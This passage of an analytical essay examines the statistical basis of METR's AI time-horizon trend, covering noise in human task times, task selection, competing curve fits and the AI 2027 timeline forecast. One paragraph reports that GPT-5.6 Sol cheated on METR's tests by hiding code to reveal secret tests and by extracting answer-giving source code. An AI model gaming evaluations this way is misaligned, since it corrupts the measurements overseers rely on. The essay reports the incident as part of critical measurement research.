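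A twofold error in one point grows as the forecaster extends the line. Four years after the last point, the true quantity has doubled eight more times. The line from the first point to the last started that period one doubling too high and has risen by ten doublings since, so the forecast is three doublings, or eight times, too high.

Errors of this kind are likely in AI data because the newest systems are usually the hardest to measure. Companies tend to disclose less about these systems, which also come closest to the limit of existing tests.

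### Points computed from a trend

Points calculated from an earlier trend make the line look better supported than it is. Suppose a forecaster measures a quantity in two successive years, finds 0 and 0.8 OOMs, and extends that trend to fill in the next three years with 1.6, 2.4 and 3.2. A line through the five points has an R² of 1, and the usual formula gives its slope a standard error of zero. If each real measurement has a standard error of half an OOM, the true standard error of the slope is 0.7 OOMs a year, almost as large as the slope.

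Aschenbrenner's figure for past algorithmic gains is a mild case, since he obtained it by multiplying a trend rate by elapsed time. More recently, some forecasters have extended METR's chart by working out time horizons from scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. A horizon worked out this way is based on the relation between the index and METR's results for earlier models. It is evidence that the index has kept rising, but it can't confirm that the relation still holds. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that these extrapolations "dramatically over-estimate" the length of the real research tasks that AI can do.

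### How METR turns test results into hours

Nguyen and Fithian stress that METR doesn't use release dates to calculate a system's horizon, so the exponential growth in its points comes from the data.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, combined two existing sets of tasks, HCAST and RE-Bench, with 66 new shorter ones. The original suite had 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. Time Horizon 1.1, the suite METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks: 157 from HCAST, 66 short ones and 5 from RE-Bench. A program scores every attempt as a pass or a fail.

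To find how long each task takes a person, METR usually has several software engineers try it and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks, it had no usable times, often because too few people succeeded, so it relied on an expert's estimate.

Each AI attempts each task about eight times, and METR fits a curve to its success rate:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t))),

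where t is the human time for the task. The fit chooses two numbers for each AI. One is h, the time horizon, where p is 50%. The other is β, which controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR gives less weight to each task from a large family, so that a dozen near-copies don't count as a dozen separate tests. In a second step, METR fits its trend line to these horizons.

β strongly affects how a horizon should be read. The length at which an AI succeeds 80% of the time is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026, h was 11 hours 59 minutes and the 80% horizon was about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. With a curve that shallow, predicted success on a 30-hour task is still 37%. METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so the data barely constrain the lower part of the curve.

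Some critics suspected that the logistic curve itself produced the exponential trend. One of them ignored which tasks each AI had solved, used only its overall score and the spread of task lengths, assumed a fixed slope, and got nearly the same trend. This shows that the horizon contains little information beyond the overall score, but not that the trend is an artefact, because an exponential trend still requires scores to rise in a particular pattern over time. A METR researcher replied that many other curves give the same trend. The logarithm of human time matters more than the shape of the curve, because it determines how much each additional solved task adds to the horizon.

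### Noise in the human times

Alexander Barry examined the human times in a research note that METR published on 20 March 2026. He measured how much times varied when several people had completed the same task, and compared experts' estimates with the times of successful attempts for tasks that had both. He found that about 80% of single attempts fall within 3x of a task's true length, and about 80% of the estimates within 4x. As standard deviations, these errors are about 0.34 and 0.46 OOMs, so the estimated lengths are roughly as uncertain as the half-OOM guesses in the earlier examples.

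The first step of METR's calculation puts human time on the horizontal axis, so errors in the recorded times flatten the success curve, which lowers the 80% horizon. The errors also raise the 50% horizon of the strongest systems. The highest of many noisy figures are usually too high, so the tasks with the longest recorded times mostly take less time than recorded. If an AI solves a task recorded as 20 hours that really takes 8, it gets credit for 20.

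Barry can't remove the noise, since nobody knows the true lengths. He used a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate", which adds more noise to find out what noise does. It has four steps:

1. Decide how large the existing noise is. Barry multiplied task lengths by random factors whose logarithms had a standard deviation of 1.05 for estimated tasks and 0.78/√n for tasks with n successful human attempts. He treated the short tasks as exact.
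2. Add further noise with λ times the original variance, and make 200 noisy copies of the data for each value of λ.
3. Recalculate the AI's horizon on every copy and fit the curve exp(cλ) to the ratio between the new horizon and the published one.
4. Set λ to −1, which stands for removing the noise that was there at the start, and read off the corrected horizon.

For Opus 4.6, this cut the horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes, a reduction of 36%. That implies a c of 0.45, so adding the same amount of noise again would raise the horizon by about 57% on average.

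The last step is an extrapolation from data with extra noise to data with none, and the individual simulations varied widely. When Barry added about as much noise as the data already contained, the 95% range of effects ran from no change to an increase of 150%. He thinks the true correction for leading models could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. As a cruder check, Barry treated every task longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task. Recent horizons fell by only 10% to 15%, and some stayed above 8 hours, so a few greatly overestimated tasks can't fully explain the recent horizons.

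The correction brought the results of different statistical choices closer together. Before it, fitting a separate slope for each AI gave Opus 4.6 a much longer horizon than fitting one shared slope. Afterwards, four versions of the calculation put its horizon between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes.

### Other choices that move the horizon

Several other sources of error affect the estimate for Opus 4.6 about as much as noise in the human times does. When Barry wrote, Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon of any model METR had tested, so its horizon was the closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

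Improving a model's results can shorten its 50% horizon. When Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled. Under the logistic curve, failure on a very easy task is almost impossible, so a few such failures flatten the fitted curve and move the point where it crosses 50% toward longer tasks. Removing those failures steepens the curve and moves that point back.

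The choice of tasks matters even more. About 15% of the suite is public, including all five RE-Bench tasks, so AI companies could have trained on those tasks. On the private tasks alone, the horizon of Opus 4.6 drops by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons change by 5% to 10%. Almost all of the drop comes from RE-Bench. On one RE-Bench task, training a small chatbot, Opus 4.5 never succeeded and Opus 4.6 always did. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Barry's explanation is that Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimisation problems like these, and that a handful of tasks can move a horizon by hours.

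The table gives the size of each change for Opus 4.6. The last column gives the equivalent in days of progress if horizons double every 129 days, roughly the rate since 2023.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon | Change | Days of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (published estimate) | 11 h 59 min | | |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as solved | about 9 h | −25% | 53 |
| Give every AI the same slope | about 8 h 20 min | −30% | 67 |
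| Correct for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min | −36% | 84 |
| Use private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | −40% | 95 |
| Use private tasks only and correct for noise | 5 h 20 min | −55% | 151 |

Every change in the table lowers the estimate, but most stay within METR's confidence interval, which often extends a factor of two in each direction. METR calculates the interval with a bootstrap, repeatedly drawing task families, tasks and attempts at random from its own data, with replacement, and refitting the curve each time. In the older suite, the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, a factor of about 11.

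The intervals are wide because there are few long tasks. The original suite had only 14 tasks that take a person between one and four hours, the range in which the best systems of 2025 were improving. Running each task eight times helps less than eight independent attempts would, because the later attempts mostly repeat the result of the first. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if an AI's attempts at a task were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts would be all passes or all failures, but 83% are.

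METR also made a mistake in its fitting procedure, which until 3 March 2026 penalized large values of β and so made every curve slightly too shallow. This raised the estimated horizons of the strongest models, by up to 20% for recent ones, and tended to lower those of the weakest. Both effects made the trend steeper, so this error grew with time.

### Why the doubling time moves less than the level

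Cutting the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36% removes 0.65 of a doubling, which changes the trend more when the line covers fewer doublings. Dror Poleg, who charts METR's results on his site *Old/New*, gives the fitted doubling time as about 188 days over the whole series and about 129 days since 2023. If we treat the trend as a line from its first point to its last, seven years at 188 days contain 13.6 doublings, and removing 0.65 lengthens the doubling time by 5%, to 197 days. The same cut lengthens a 129-day doubling time by 8%, to 140 days, over three years and by 30%, to 167 days, over one year.

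The correction therefore matters most for claims that progress has recently sped up. Barry found that noise in the human times had no substantial effect on 50% horizons before Opus 4.5, so removing it would lower only the newest points, by an uncertain amount. That might eliminate an acceleration inferred from the last few models, though the long-run doubling time can still hold.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through both steps of the calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were all too high or all too low by as much as people typically differ, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3.

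The two results are consistent because all the AIs attempt the same tasks. If METR's engineers are unusually fast, every horizon is too short by a similar factor, so the line shifts down but keeps its slope. At a doubling time of 129 days, an error of a factor of 2.3 changes the date the line reaches a given horizon by about five months.

ErnestScribbler's confidence intervals widened by only 14%. If the errors are independent and combine like the OOMs above, the noise in human times is about half the error METR already counted. This is consistent with Barry's view that task selection is the larger problem.

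METR's average uses only successful human attempts, although a failed attempt is a sign that the task takes longer than the successes suggest. One of ErnestScribbler's corrections counts the failures, which raised horizons by 28% to 47%. Barry did not account for failed attempts, so his lower figures for Opus 4.6 should not be read as the best estimate.

The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's stronger engineers tended to take the harder tasks, because the recorded times would then be too short by a larger factor for long tasks than for short ones. If that bias amounted to a factor of two between the shortest and longest tasks, the true trend would contain one more doubling, and the long-run doubling time would be about 175 days instead of 188.

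METR (2026) found the same long-run doubling time, 196 days, with its old task suite and with Time Horizon 1.1. Some of that agreement is automatic, because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new suite and used their old horizons in both fits. Those three points anchor the early end of the line.

Nguyen and Fithian offer a different reason to trust the slope more than the hours. Their statistical model gives each AI a unitless ability score and uses a separate function to convert human time into difficulty. When they rescaled the ability scores to METR's axis, the scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. Their own corrected time horizons matched less closely, and some fall outside METR's 95% intervals. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of rising ability on these tasks, with labels in hours that are only approximate. A forecast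 based on a particular number of hours, such as a working month, depends on those labels.

### Beyond the longest task

The errors described so far are small compared with those that appear when an AI becomes too capable for the test suite. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest example. When METR (2026) tested it in June, it cheated more often than any other public model METR had run with the same standard software. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the AI exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer.

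The model's horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored its cheating. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings. At 129 days per doubling, the choice of scoring rule alone accounts for more than a year and a half of progress. The two higher figures are also far longer than any task in the suite, so they are extrapolations from the fitted curve.

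Forecasters who use METR's data can overlook this uncertainty. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends METR's trend to estimate when horizons will reach a working week, month and year. It follows METR's rule of leaving out models with horizons above 16 hours and resamples the remaining models 10,000 times to get a range of dates. By the paper's own account, the range reflects "variation across the selected models, not uncertainty in METR's task sample". According to Barry, the task sample is the main source of uncertainty. The 16-hour rule also adds bias, because removing points for being too high tends to flatten a line.

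METR has since changed what it measures. In September 2026, it tested the capabilities of Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a new assessment for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones and open-ended tasks that require judgement. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

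Longer tasks address the most obvious limit of the old suite, but they are expensive to time. If METR has to estimate more of the lengths, more of the points will have errors that could reach 4x or more. Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising in proportion to the logarithm of human time beyond about a day. If it rises more slowly there, horizons could increase sharply with little real improvement in the systems. If it rises faster, horizons could stall while the systems keep improving.

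## Testing whether the data favour one curve over another

Better measurements would reduce the errors in METR's points, but a forecaster would still have to decide which points to keep, what scale to plot them on, how heavily to penalise a curve for missing a point, and which family of curves to try. Several people have made these decisions differently with METR's data, and their forecasts of the same event differ by years.

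### Choosing the points

The projection to 2030 in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* is based on the 10 models, out of METR's 32, that have "gpt" in their names, a selection that no theory of AI progress would justify. It includes four versions of GPT-4 and gpt-oss-120b, which is not on METR's list of state-of-the-art systems. It leaves out o1-preview and o3, which are on that list and were also made by OpenAI, only because their names don't contain "gpt".

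The slope changes little with the choice of models. The ten models give a doubling time of about 7 months for METR's 80% horizon, and all 32 give 6.8 months, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 7.8. The width of that interval matters more, because over five years a quantity that doubles every 6.0 months grows about 1,000-fold, and one that doubles every 7.8 months grows about 200-fold.

The same paper charts the doubling times of twelve AI metrics, from training compute to patents, and the selection is a bigger problem here. The researchers began with 298 series, some of them subsets of others. They kept a series only if an exponential curve fitted it with an R² of at least 0.50, the doubling time was positive and its confidence interval was reasonably narrow. They chose the twelve from the 158 that remained. A series that had levelled off or fluctuated widely would probably have been excluded,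 so the chart can show how fast the growing metrics grow but not how many AI metrics grow exponentially. The researchers also discarded Epoch AI's estimates unless Epoch AI had labelled them "Confident". That filter is better because it removes weak estimates regardless of the trend they form.

### Converting scores into hours

Some critics say that METR's exponential comes largely from the conversion of test scores into time. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, solved about 66% of METR's original tasks, GPT-5 about 70% and Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, about 75%. Scores rose by about nine percentage points in seven months, but on METR's chart the time horizon of Opus 4.5 is about double that of GPT-5 and triple that of o3. In the LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot* (2025), the pseudonymous writer shash42 gets the same straight line from HCAST scores alone.

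A steady rise in score can appear as exponential growth in time horizon because of how METR's tasks are spread across lengths. If 100 tasks were spaced evenly over ten doublings of length, from 1 minute to about 17 hours, and an AI solved every task shorter than its horizon and none that were longer, each doubling of the horizon would add ten points to its score. A steady gain of ten points a year would then appear as a horizon that doubles every year. The score must eventually flatten because it can't go above 100%, but the horizon has no upper limit.

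A METR researcher replied that the team deliberately built the suite to cover a wide range of task lengths, and that its empirical finding was about how success falls as tasks get longer. The method doesn't produce an exponential trend on every benchmark, because many benchmarks cover too narrow a range of lengths, and on others human time is a poor guide to what AIs find hard. Nguyen and Fithian mention that METR tried its method on video understanding and found only a weak link between the two. The researcher also argued that time is a natural scale for complexity. For example, buying groceries consists of driving to the shop, shopping and driving back. If each level of complexity combines several tasks from the level below, each level multiplies the time.

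I find the reply convincing on the narrow charge.

The steady rise in scores is a fact about the AIs, and the spread of task lengths lets METR express it in hours. But usefulness needn't grow exponentially just because the horizon in hours does. The same researcher guessed that doubling an assistant's horizon might speed up work on much longer tasks by only about 1.2 times, because a person would intervene half as often but need longer each time.

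The choice of curve may also depend on how the horizon is defined. METR uses the task length at which an AI succeeds 50% of the time. One proposal instead uses the length at which an AI and METR's human testers succeed equally often, since people also fail more often as tasks get longer. By that definition, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years. If better-motivated testers would have done about twice as well on the longest tasks, its horizon was 36 minutes. The proposal's author warned readers not to make much of the larger figure. He argued that on this definition the trend is hyperbolic, reaching infinity at a finite date, while METR's measure can keep growing exponentially.

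### Four curves through the same points

In a LessWrong post, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss (2026) tested what happens when only the family of curves changes. METR fits the horizons first and the trend line afterwards, whereas Moss fitted everything at once with a Bayesian version of the models that examiners use to grade students. In this model, each AI has an ability, which follows a curve over time. Each task has a difficulty, which rises with the logarithm of the time humans need but also varies among tasks of the same length. A straight line in ability means exponential growth in the horizon, so any upward bend means superexponential growth.

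Moss fitted four curve shapes to the results from Time Horizon 1.1, METR's newer task suite. The table gives the average date when each curve reaches a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years, with 95% intervals. AI Futures, the group behind *AI 2027*, has linked the 125-year level to an automated coder.

| Ability over time | Growth of the horizon | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Exponential | Sept 2028 (Mar 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to Oct 2033) |
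| Quadratic | Superexponential | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 to Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (July 2028 to Mar 2032) |
| Power law | Superexponential as fitted | Jan 2028 (May 2027 to Jan 2029) | June 2030 (Dec 2028 to Jan 2033) |
| Saturating | Levels off | Almost never | Almost never |

The four curves fit the past about equally well. Moss scored them by how well each predicts results left out of the fit, and the scores differed by at most about 6 points on a logarithmic scale. An AI's repeated attempts at a task mostly give the same result, which inflates this difference. It would correspond to a likelihood ratio of about 400 only if every attempt were independent evidence. The left-out results also come from dates within the period the data cover, where the curves nearly coincide.

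The linear and quadratic curves diverge quickly beyond the existing data. A horizon of 125 years is 1,500 times as long as a horizon of one month, or 10.6 doublings. The linear curve takes 46 months to grow that much, and the quadratic takes 25. Each interval in the table also assumes that its own curve is the right one. Giving the two curves equal weight would produce an interval from about 2028 to 2033, and the weights would have to come from outside the data. "Your priors rule here", Moss wrote. He also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The data barely changed the range of dates he had assumed at the start, because METR's results were almost equally probable whichever date was true.

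A METR researcher objected that METR has data back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that only the linear curve and a slightly superexponential power law would fit the whole range well. Moss merged the old and new suites and refitted all four curves. Their scores were closer together, within about 3 points, so the longer record did not narrow the choice. All four also had trouble fitting a visible kink in the trend at about the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in mid-2024, because each is a single smooth curve. Moss wanted to try two straight lines joined near the release of o1, but he didn't run that model on the merged data because the fits took too long. He thinks the recent data alone are probably the better basis for a forecast.

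The choice of data points matters about as much as the choice of curve. On the recent data, the linear curve gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval from 3.7 to 5.1. METR's figure for the whole period since 2019 is 196 days, or 6.4 months. At that rate, the 10.6 doublings would take 68 months instead of 46. So two people who both believe in exponential growth can differ by nearly two years on those doublings alone.

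Moss also claimed that METR overstates horizons at 80% success roughly tenfold. Some tasks are far harder than others of the same length, and the hard ones lower the average success rate more than the easy ones raise it. For Opus 4.5, he found an 80% horizon of about 110 minutes on a task of typical difficulty but about 5 minutes on a task picked at random. METR's figure was 42 minutes. METR's researchers replied that their curve already reflects the spread in difficulty, because they fit it to easy and hard tasks alike. Moss withdrew his claim that METR measures the horizon for a typical task, but he doubted that its figure matches the horizon for a random task either. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss had mistaken errors in METR's estimated task lengths for real differences in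 difficulty.

The dispute is mostly about the level of the line. Moss says it moves the dates by no more than about a year. That holds for the quadratic curve in his own results, where switching from the typical to the random task delays a month-long 80% horizon by 11 months, but on the linear curve the delay is 20 months. The linear delay is longer because the same lost doublings take longer to recover when growth doesn't accelerate.

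### An S-curve with its midpoint in June 2025

Ge and colleagues reached their midpoint of 6 June 2025 by fitting the curve

h = γ × σ(δ₁d + δ₂), where σ(x) = eˣ / (1 + eˣ),

to the horizons h and release dates d of METR's 15 leading models. Here γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the steepness and the date of the midpoint. They picked the values that minimize the average squared error in minutes. METR minimizes the squared error in the logarithm of minutes.

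This difference in the loss function, the rule that scores a miss, strongly affects which curve fits best. GPT-4 has a horizon of about 4 minutes. If a curve puts it at 1 minute, the squared error is 9. If the curve also misses a recent model's 160-minute horizon by 10%, or 16 minutes, the squared error is 256. The miss on the recent model therefore counts about 28 times as much as the fourfold miss on GPT-4 when errors are measured in minutes, but the fourfold miss counts about 200 times as much when they are measured in logarithms.

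A curve fitted to time horizons in minutes depends almost entirely on the newest models. From o1-preview in September 2024 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, horizons grew by a roughly steady number of minutes per month. After years near zero, that steady rise looks like the middle of an S-curve. On a logarithmic chart, all 15 models lie close to a straight line. An S-curve is straight on that chart only well before its midpoint, so a fit to the logarithms tends to put the midpoint after the last data point, which is what METR found.

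The logarithmic rule suits these data better, because METR's errors are proportional, usually about a factor of two each way. Squared error in minutes treats the 4-minute estimate for GPT-4 as if it were as uncertain, in minutes, as the two-hour estimate for GPT-5. Fitting in minutes does give more weight to recent models, which are a better guide to next year than GPT-2 is, but a forecaster can get the same benefit by dropping the old models and keeping the logarithms, as Moss did.

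Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for their S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential, or typical misses of 5 and 18 minutes. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, since METR's curve was not meant to minimize errors in minutes. The gap is also small compared with the measurement error. Even if the exponential's whole error came from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the curve would miss each by about 50 minutes, on horizons of two to three hours.

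Ge and colleagues make a stronger claim in their abstract and title than in the body of their paper. They write in the abstract that "the data does not support exponential growth", and the version for the machine-learning conference ICML is titled *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026). In the body, they describe their work as a plausible alternative and say they don't aim to offer a rigorous forecast. The evidence supports the more cautious claim. They showed that an S-curve fits the data to November 2025 under one reasonable-looking rule, and that METR had dismissed this possibility too quickly.

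### Checking the S-curve against later models

An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, so this curve's ceiling is about twice the horizon in mid-2025. On the old task suite, o3 had a horizon of about an hour and a half in April 2025, and GPT-5 had one of a little over two hours in August. The fitted curve passes close to both, so the horizon at its midpoint lies between them, and its ceiling is between three and four and a half hours.

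METR's first estimate for Opus 4.5 on the same suite was 4 hours 49 minutes. METR published it before Ge and colleagues posted their paper, but their fit stops at GPT-5.1 Codex Max, so Opus 4.5 is still a new point for testing the curve. The estimate is above the curve's ceiling, but it isn't decisive evidence against the curve. The upper end of its 95% interval is 11 times the lower end, and METR (2026) stressed that its error bars should be taken seriously.

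Later models had longer horizons, but METR measured them on Time Horizon 1.1, which gives different estimates from the old suite for the same model. It raised Opus 4.5's horizon only from 289 to 320 minutes, but raised GPT-5's by roughly half, to 214 minutes. If every old horizon rose by half, the S-curve's ceiling would be about five to seven hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, and METR put Claude Mythos, the last point on its plot, at 16 hours or more.

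The strength of the evidence against a 6-hour ceiling depends on how precise METR's estimates are. A rival curve that passes exactly through the 12 hours measured for Opus 4.6 is favoured over the ceiling by a likelihood ratio of about 7 if METR's 95% interval is a factor of two each way, but only about 2 if the interval is as wide as it was for Opus 4.5. Mythos, counted as exactly 16 hours, gives ratios of about 46 and 3.5 under the same two assumptions. The ratios for the two systems can't simply be multiplied, because the systems attempted the same tasks and METR's errors for them are partly shared. Together, the two measurements make a plateau at a few hours unlikely, and this S-curve, with this midpoint, has failed its first test.

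The newer points don't rule out S-curves in general. Anyone can refit the curve with a later midpoint and a higher ceiling, and on a logarithmic chart a curve whose midpoint is still ahead looks like an exponential. METR's line, which doubles every seven months, also did badly. At that rate, GPT-5's 214-minute horizon would have grown to about 6.4 hours by February 2026, roughly half of what METR measured for Opus 4.6. The newer points fit an exponential only if it grows faster than the one METR published in 2025.

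### The two-part model and what would test it

Ge and colleagues also offered a more elaborate model, in which a system's horizon is the product of its base ability and a boost from training in step-by-step reasoning:

h = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂ × r).

Base ability (b) and reasoning (r) both follow S-curves over time, and r counts only for AI models that reason before answering. The fitted midpoint is 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The fitted model nearly matches METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off.

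The idea behind it is that several S-curves multiplied together can look exponential. As one technology matures, another takes off. Ge and colleagues prove this for k technologies whose midpoints are evenly spaced, α apart. Between the first midpoint and the last, the product at time x is roughly

exp(−(α/2) × (k − x/α)²).

The growth rate of this expression is k − x/α, which is the number of technologies that haven't yet reached their midpoints. The rate is 5 when five technologies are growing, and it falls by one each time another matures. On a logarithmic chart, the line would therefore bend downward throughout. METR's line has bent upward, with horizons doubling faster since 2023 than over the whole record. The fitted version can produce this speed-up because its reasoning term switches on with o1-preview, but the theorem alone doesn't explain the trend.

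The model's forecast differs from METR's only after July 2026. If its curve stayed flat after that while METR's line doubled every seven months, they would differ by a factor of two by early 2027. That is about the size of METR's usual error, so a single measurement then could not show which forecast is right. By early 2028 the gap would be more than sixfold. A fair test would need several systems released after July 2026, measured on tasks much longer than the suite's current limit of 30 hours.

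The test also needs someone to define in advance what counts as a breakthrough as large as reasoning. Ge and colleagues say that progress will plateau "unless significant breakthroughs happen", and they leave it to specialists to say whether to expect one. Without a definition, if horizons keep growing through 2027, a defender of the model could say that a third technology had arrived, and no result could refute the model.

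### Overfitting and the value of a new prediction

A curve with more adjustable numbers can follow past points more closely, including their errors. Statisticians call this overfitting. A least-squares line fits the logarithms of the four invented values from earlier, 1, 5, 8 and 40, with an R² of 0.96. A cubic curve has four adjustable numbers, so it can pass through all four logarithms exactly, with an R² of 1. For the fifth year, the line predicts about 110, while the cubic predicts about 6,000 because it is fitted to the small bumps in the data as well as the trend.

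The usual defence is to test each curve on data not used to fit it. Nguyen and Fithian did this for the first step of METR's method, which fits a curve relating success to task length. They split METR's 79 task families into five groups, fitted each curve to four of them, and scored its predictions for the fifth. METR had already tried a separate flexible curve for each AI, which did no better than a simple logistic curve with one slope for all AIs. When Nguyen and Fithian instead had all the AIs share one flexible curve, fitted to their pooled data, it beat the logistic on all 12 of their measures. Most of the gain came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

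METR's trend over time leaves less room for such a test because it includes few leading AI models. Ge and colleagues fitted their curves to 15 of them. The trend in their two-part model has six adjustable parameters, while METR's line has two. They judged every curve on the same points they had used to fit it, which they list as a limitation, and they ask others to check which model forecasts better as new data arrive.

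Philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether such forecasts deserve extra credit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes predictivism as the view that evidence confirms a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when the theorist built the theory to fit it. Hitchcock and Sober's *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004) suggests that fitting known data is a poor method only when the theorist does nothing to guard against overfitting. A successful prediction is reassuring because nobody could have tuned the theory to a result they hadn't used. A theorist who penalizes complexity or holds back some data gets part of the same protection without waiting for new data.

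Critics have questioned whether a successful prediction shows that a theorist avoided overfitting, since a careless theorist can be lucky. In AI forecasting, one new model is often the only test available, and with a factor-of-two error on each horizon estimate, a wrong curve can easily fit the new point. A wrong curve is much less likely to fit several new points in a row, at increasing distances from the original data.

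A curve predicts a result only if the forecaster did not use that result to fit it. The date of publication is secondary. METR's March 2025 line predicts the results of every later model. A line refitted in 2026 to include those models, with a shorter doubling time, fits their results but does not predict them, and its record of predictions starts with the models that come after them. The same would be true of an S-curve refitted with a later midpoint.

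Some philosophers argue that weighing fit against simplicity works only among curves that one has some reason, independent of the data, to consider. This condition matters for Moss's comparison because he calls his choice of the quadratic "somewhat arbitrary" and says he included the saturating curve because, "well, why not?" The comparison can still show that the data don't favour one of the four curves over the others, but it gives no reason to treat them as the four most likely futures.

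### Giving the trend a mechanism

A mechanism would supply such a reason. The simplest one treats a long task as a chain of steps, all of which the AI has to get right. If it fails at a constant rate λ per minute of human work, its chance of completing a task of t minutes is

p = exp(−λt),

and its 50% horizon is 0.69/λ. GPT-4's 4-minute horizon implies a failure rate of about 17% per minute of work, and the 12 hours of Opus 4.6 imply about 0.1%. Small gains in reliability then produce long horizons. An AI that gets 99% of its steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row. At 99.5% it can manage 138, and at 99.9% almost 700. Ge and colleagues cite work by Sinha and colleagues (2025) that found this effect, in which shrinking gains in accuracy per step add up to exponential growth in task length.

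This model explains why METR's 50% and 80% horizons have grown at about the same rate, although 80% success sounds much harder to achieve. With a constant failure rate λ, the 80% horizon is 0.22/λ, a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so the two must double together.

With a constant failure rate, every AI's 50% horizon would be 3.1 times its 80% horizon, but in METR's estimates the ratio is about 3.5 for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, 5 for GPT-5 and 10 for Opus 4.6. Real success rates fall more slowly with task length than they would with a constant failure rate, probably in part because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty.

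In the talk *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, Ududec (2025), a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, relaxes the assumption. He writes the chance of success as the product of the chances of getting each step right, given that the earlier ones went well. The negative logarithm of that product, which he calls cumulative surprisal, is a sum over the steps, and he assumes that it grows as the task's length raised to a power α. The failure rate is constant if α is 1, while each extra unit of length adds less risk than the last if α is below 1. A ratio of 10 between the two horizons requires an α of about 0.5, and a ratio of 5 requires about 0.7.

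Ududec checked whether his model explained the errors left over from METR's fit. In that fit, groups of AIs tend to do unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks, which shows that the logistic curve misses something. His model removed that pattern, but errors within groups of tasks were still correlated in a way he couldn't explain, and he suspects that the model is wrong somewhere.

Other data don't distinguish the mechanism from METR's logistic curve, which METR chose for convenience. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared METR's curve with one in which success decays exponentially with human time, using problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing programs. Both curves ranked the AIs in much the same order and gave similar time horizons.

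Even a correct account of how an AI fails on one task would not explain the trend over time. If the failure rate is constant throughout a task, a horizon that doubles every seven months means a failure rate that halves every seven months, and modelling the task as a chain of steps does not explain why it would. Ge and colleagues try to explain the change over time through technologies that mature one after another. In their account, growth lasts only as long as new technologies keep arriving, so a forecaster who accepts it has to predict inventions as well as extend a line.

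## Finding the assumptions that set the date: the AI 2027 timeline model

Moss's four curves fit METR's record about equally well but reach the same horizon years apart, so a forecaster has to choose among them on other grounds. The timeline model behind *AI 2027* makes this choice explicit by giving each type of curve a probability. A simulation then combines these probabilities with estimates of about a dozen other quantities to produce a date. The model's code and revisions are public, so outsiders can check which inputs the date depends on.

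*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), written with the forecasting company FutureSearch, estimated when a leading AI company would first have a "superhuman coder". By its definition, a company reaches this point when it can use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The agents don't have to choose which experiments to run. The forecast assumes that no large catastrophe happens and that neither governments nor the companies slow the work down.

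### Two methods and their inputs

The simpler method, time-horizon extension, starts from the longest tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time in March 2025. The forecaster decides what horizon a superhuman coder would need on METR's tasks and calculates how long growth would take to reach it. The forecaster then adds a few months for making the system fast and cheap, and subtracts about one month because companies have better models internally than they have released.

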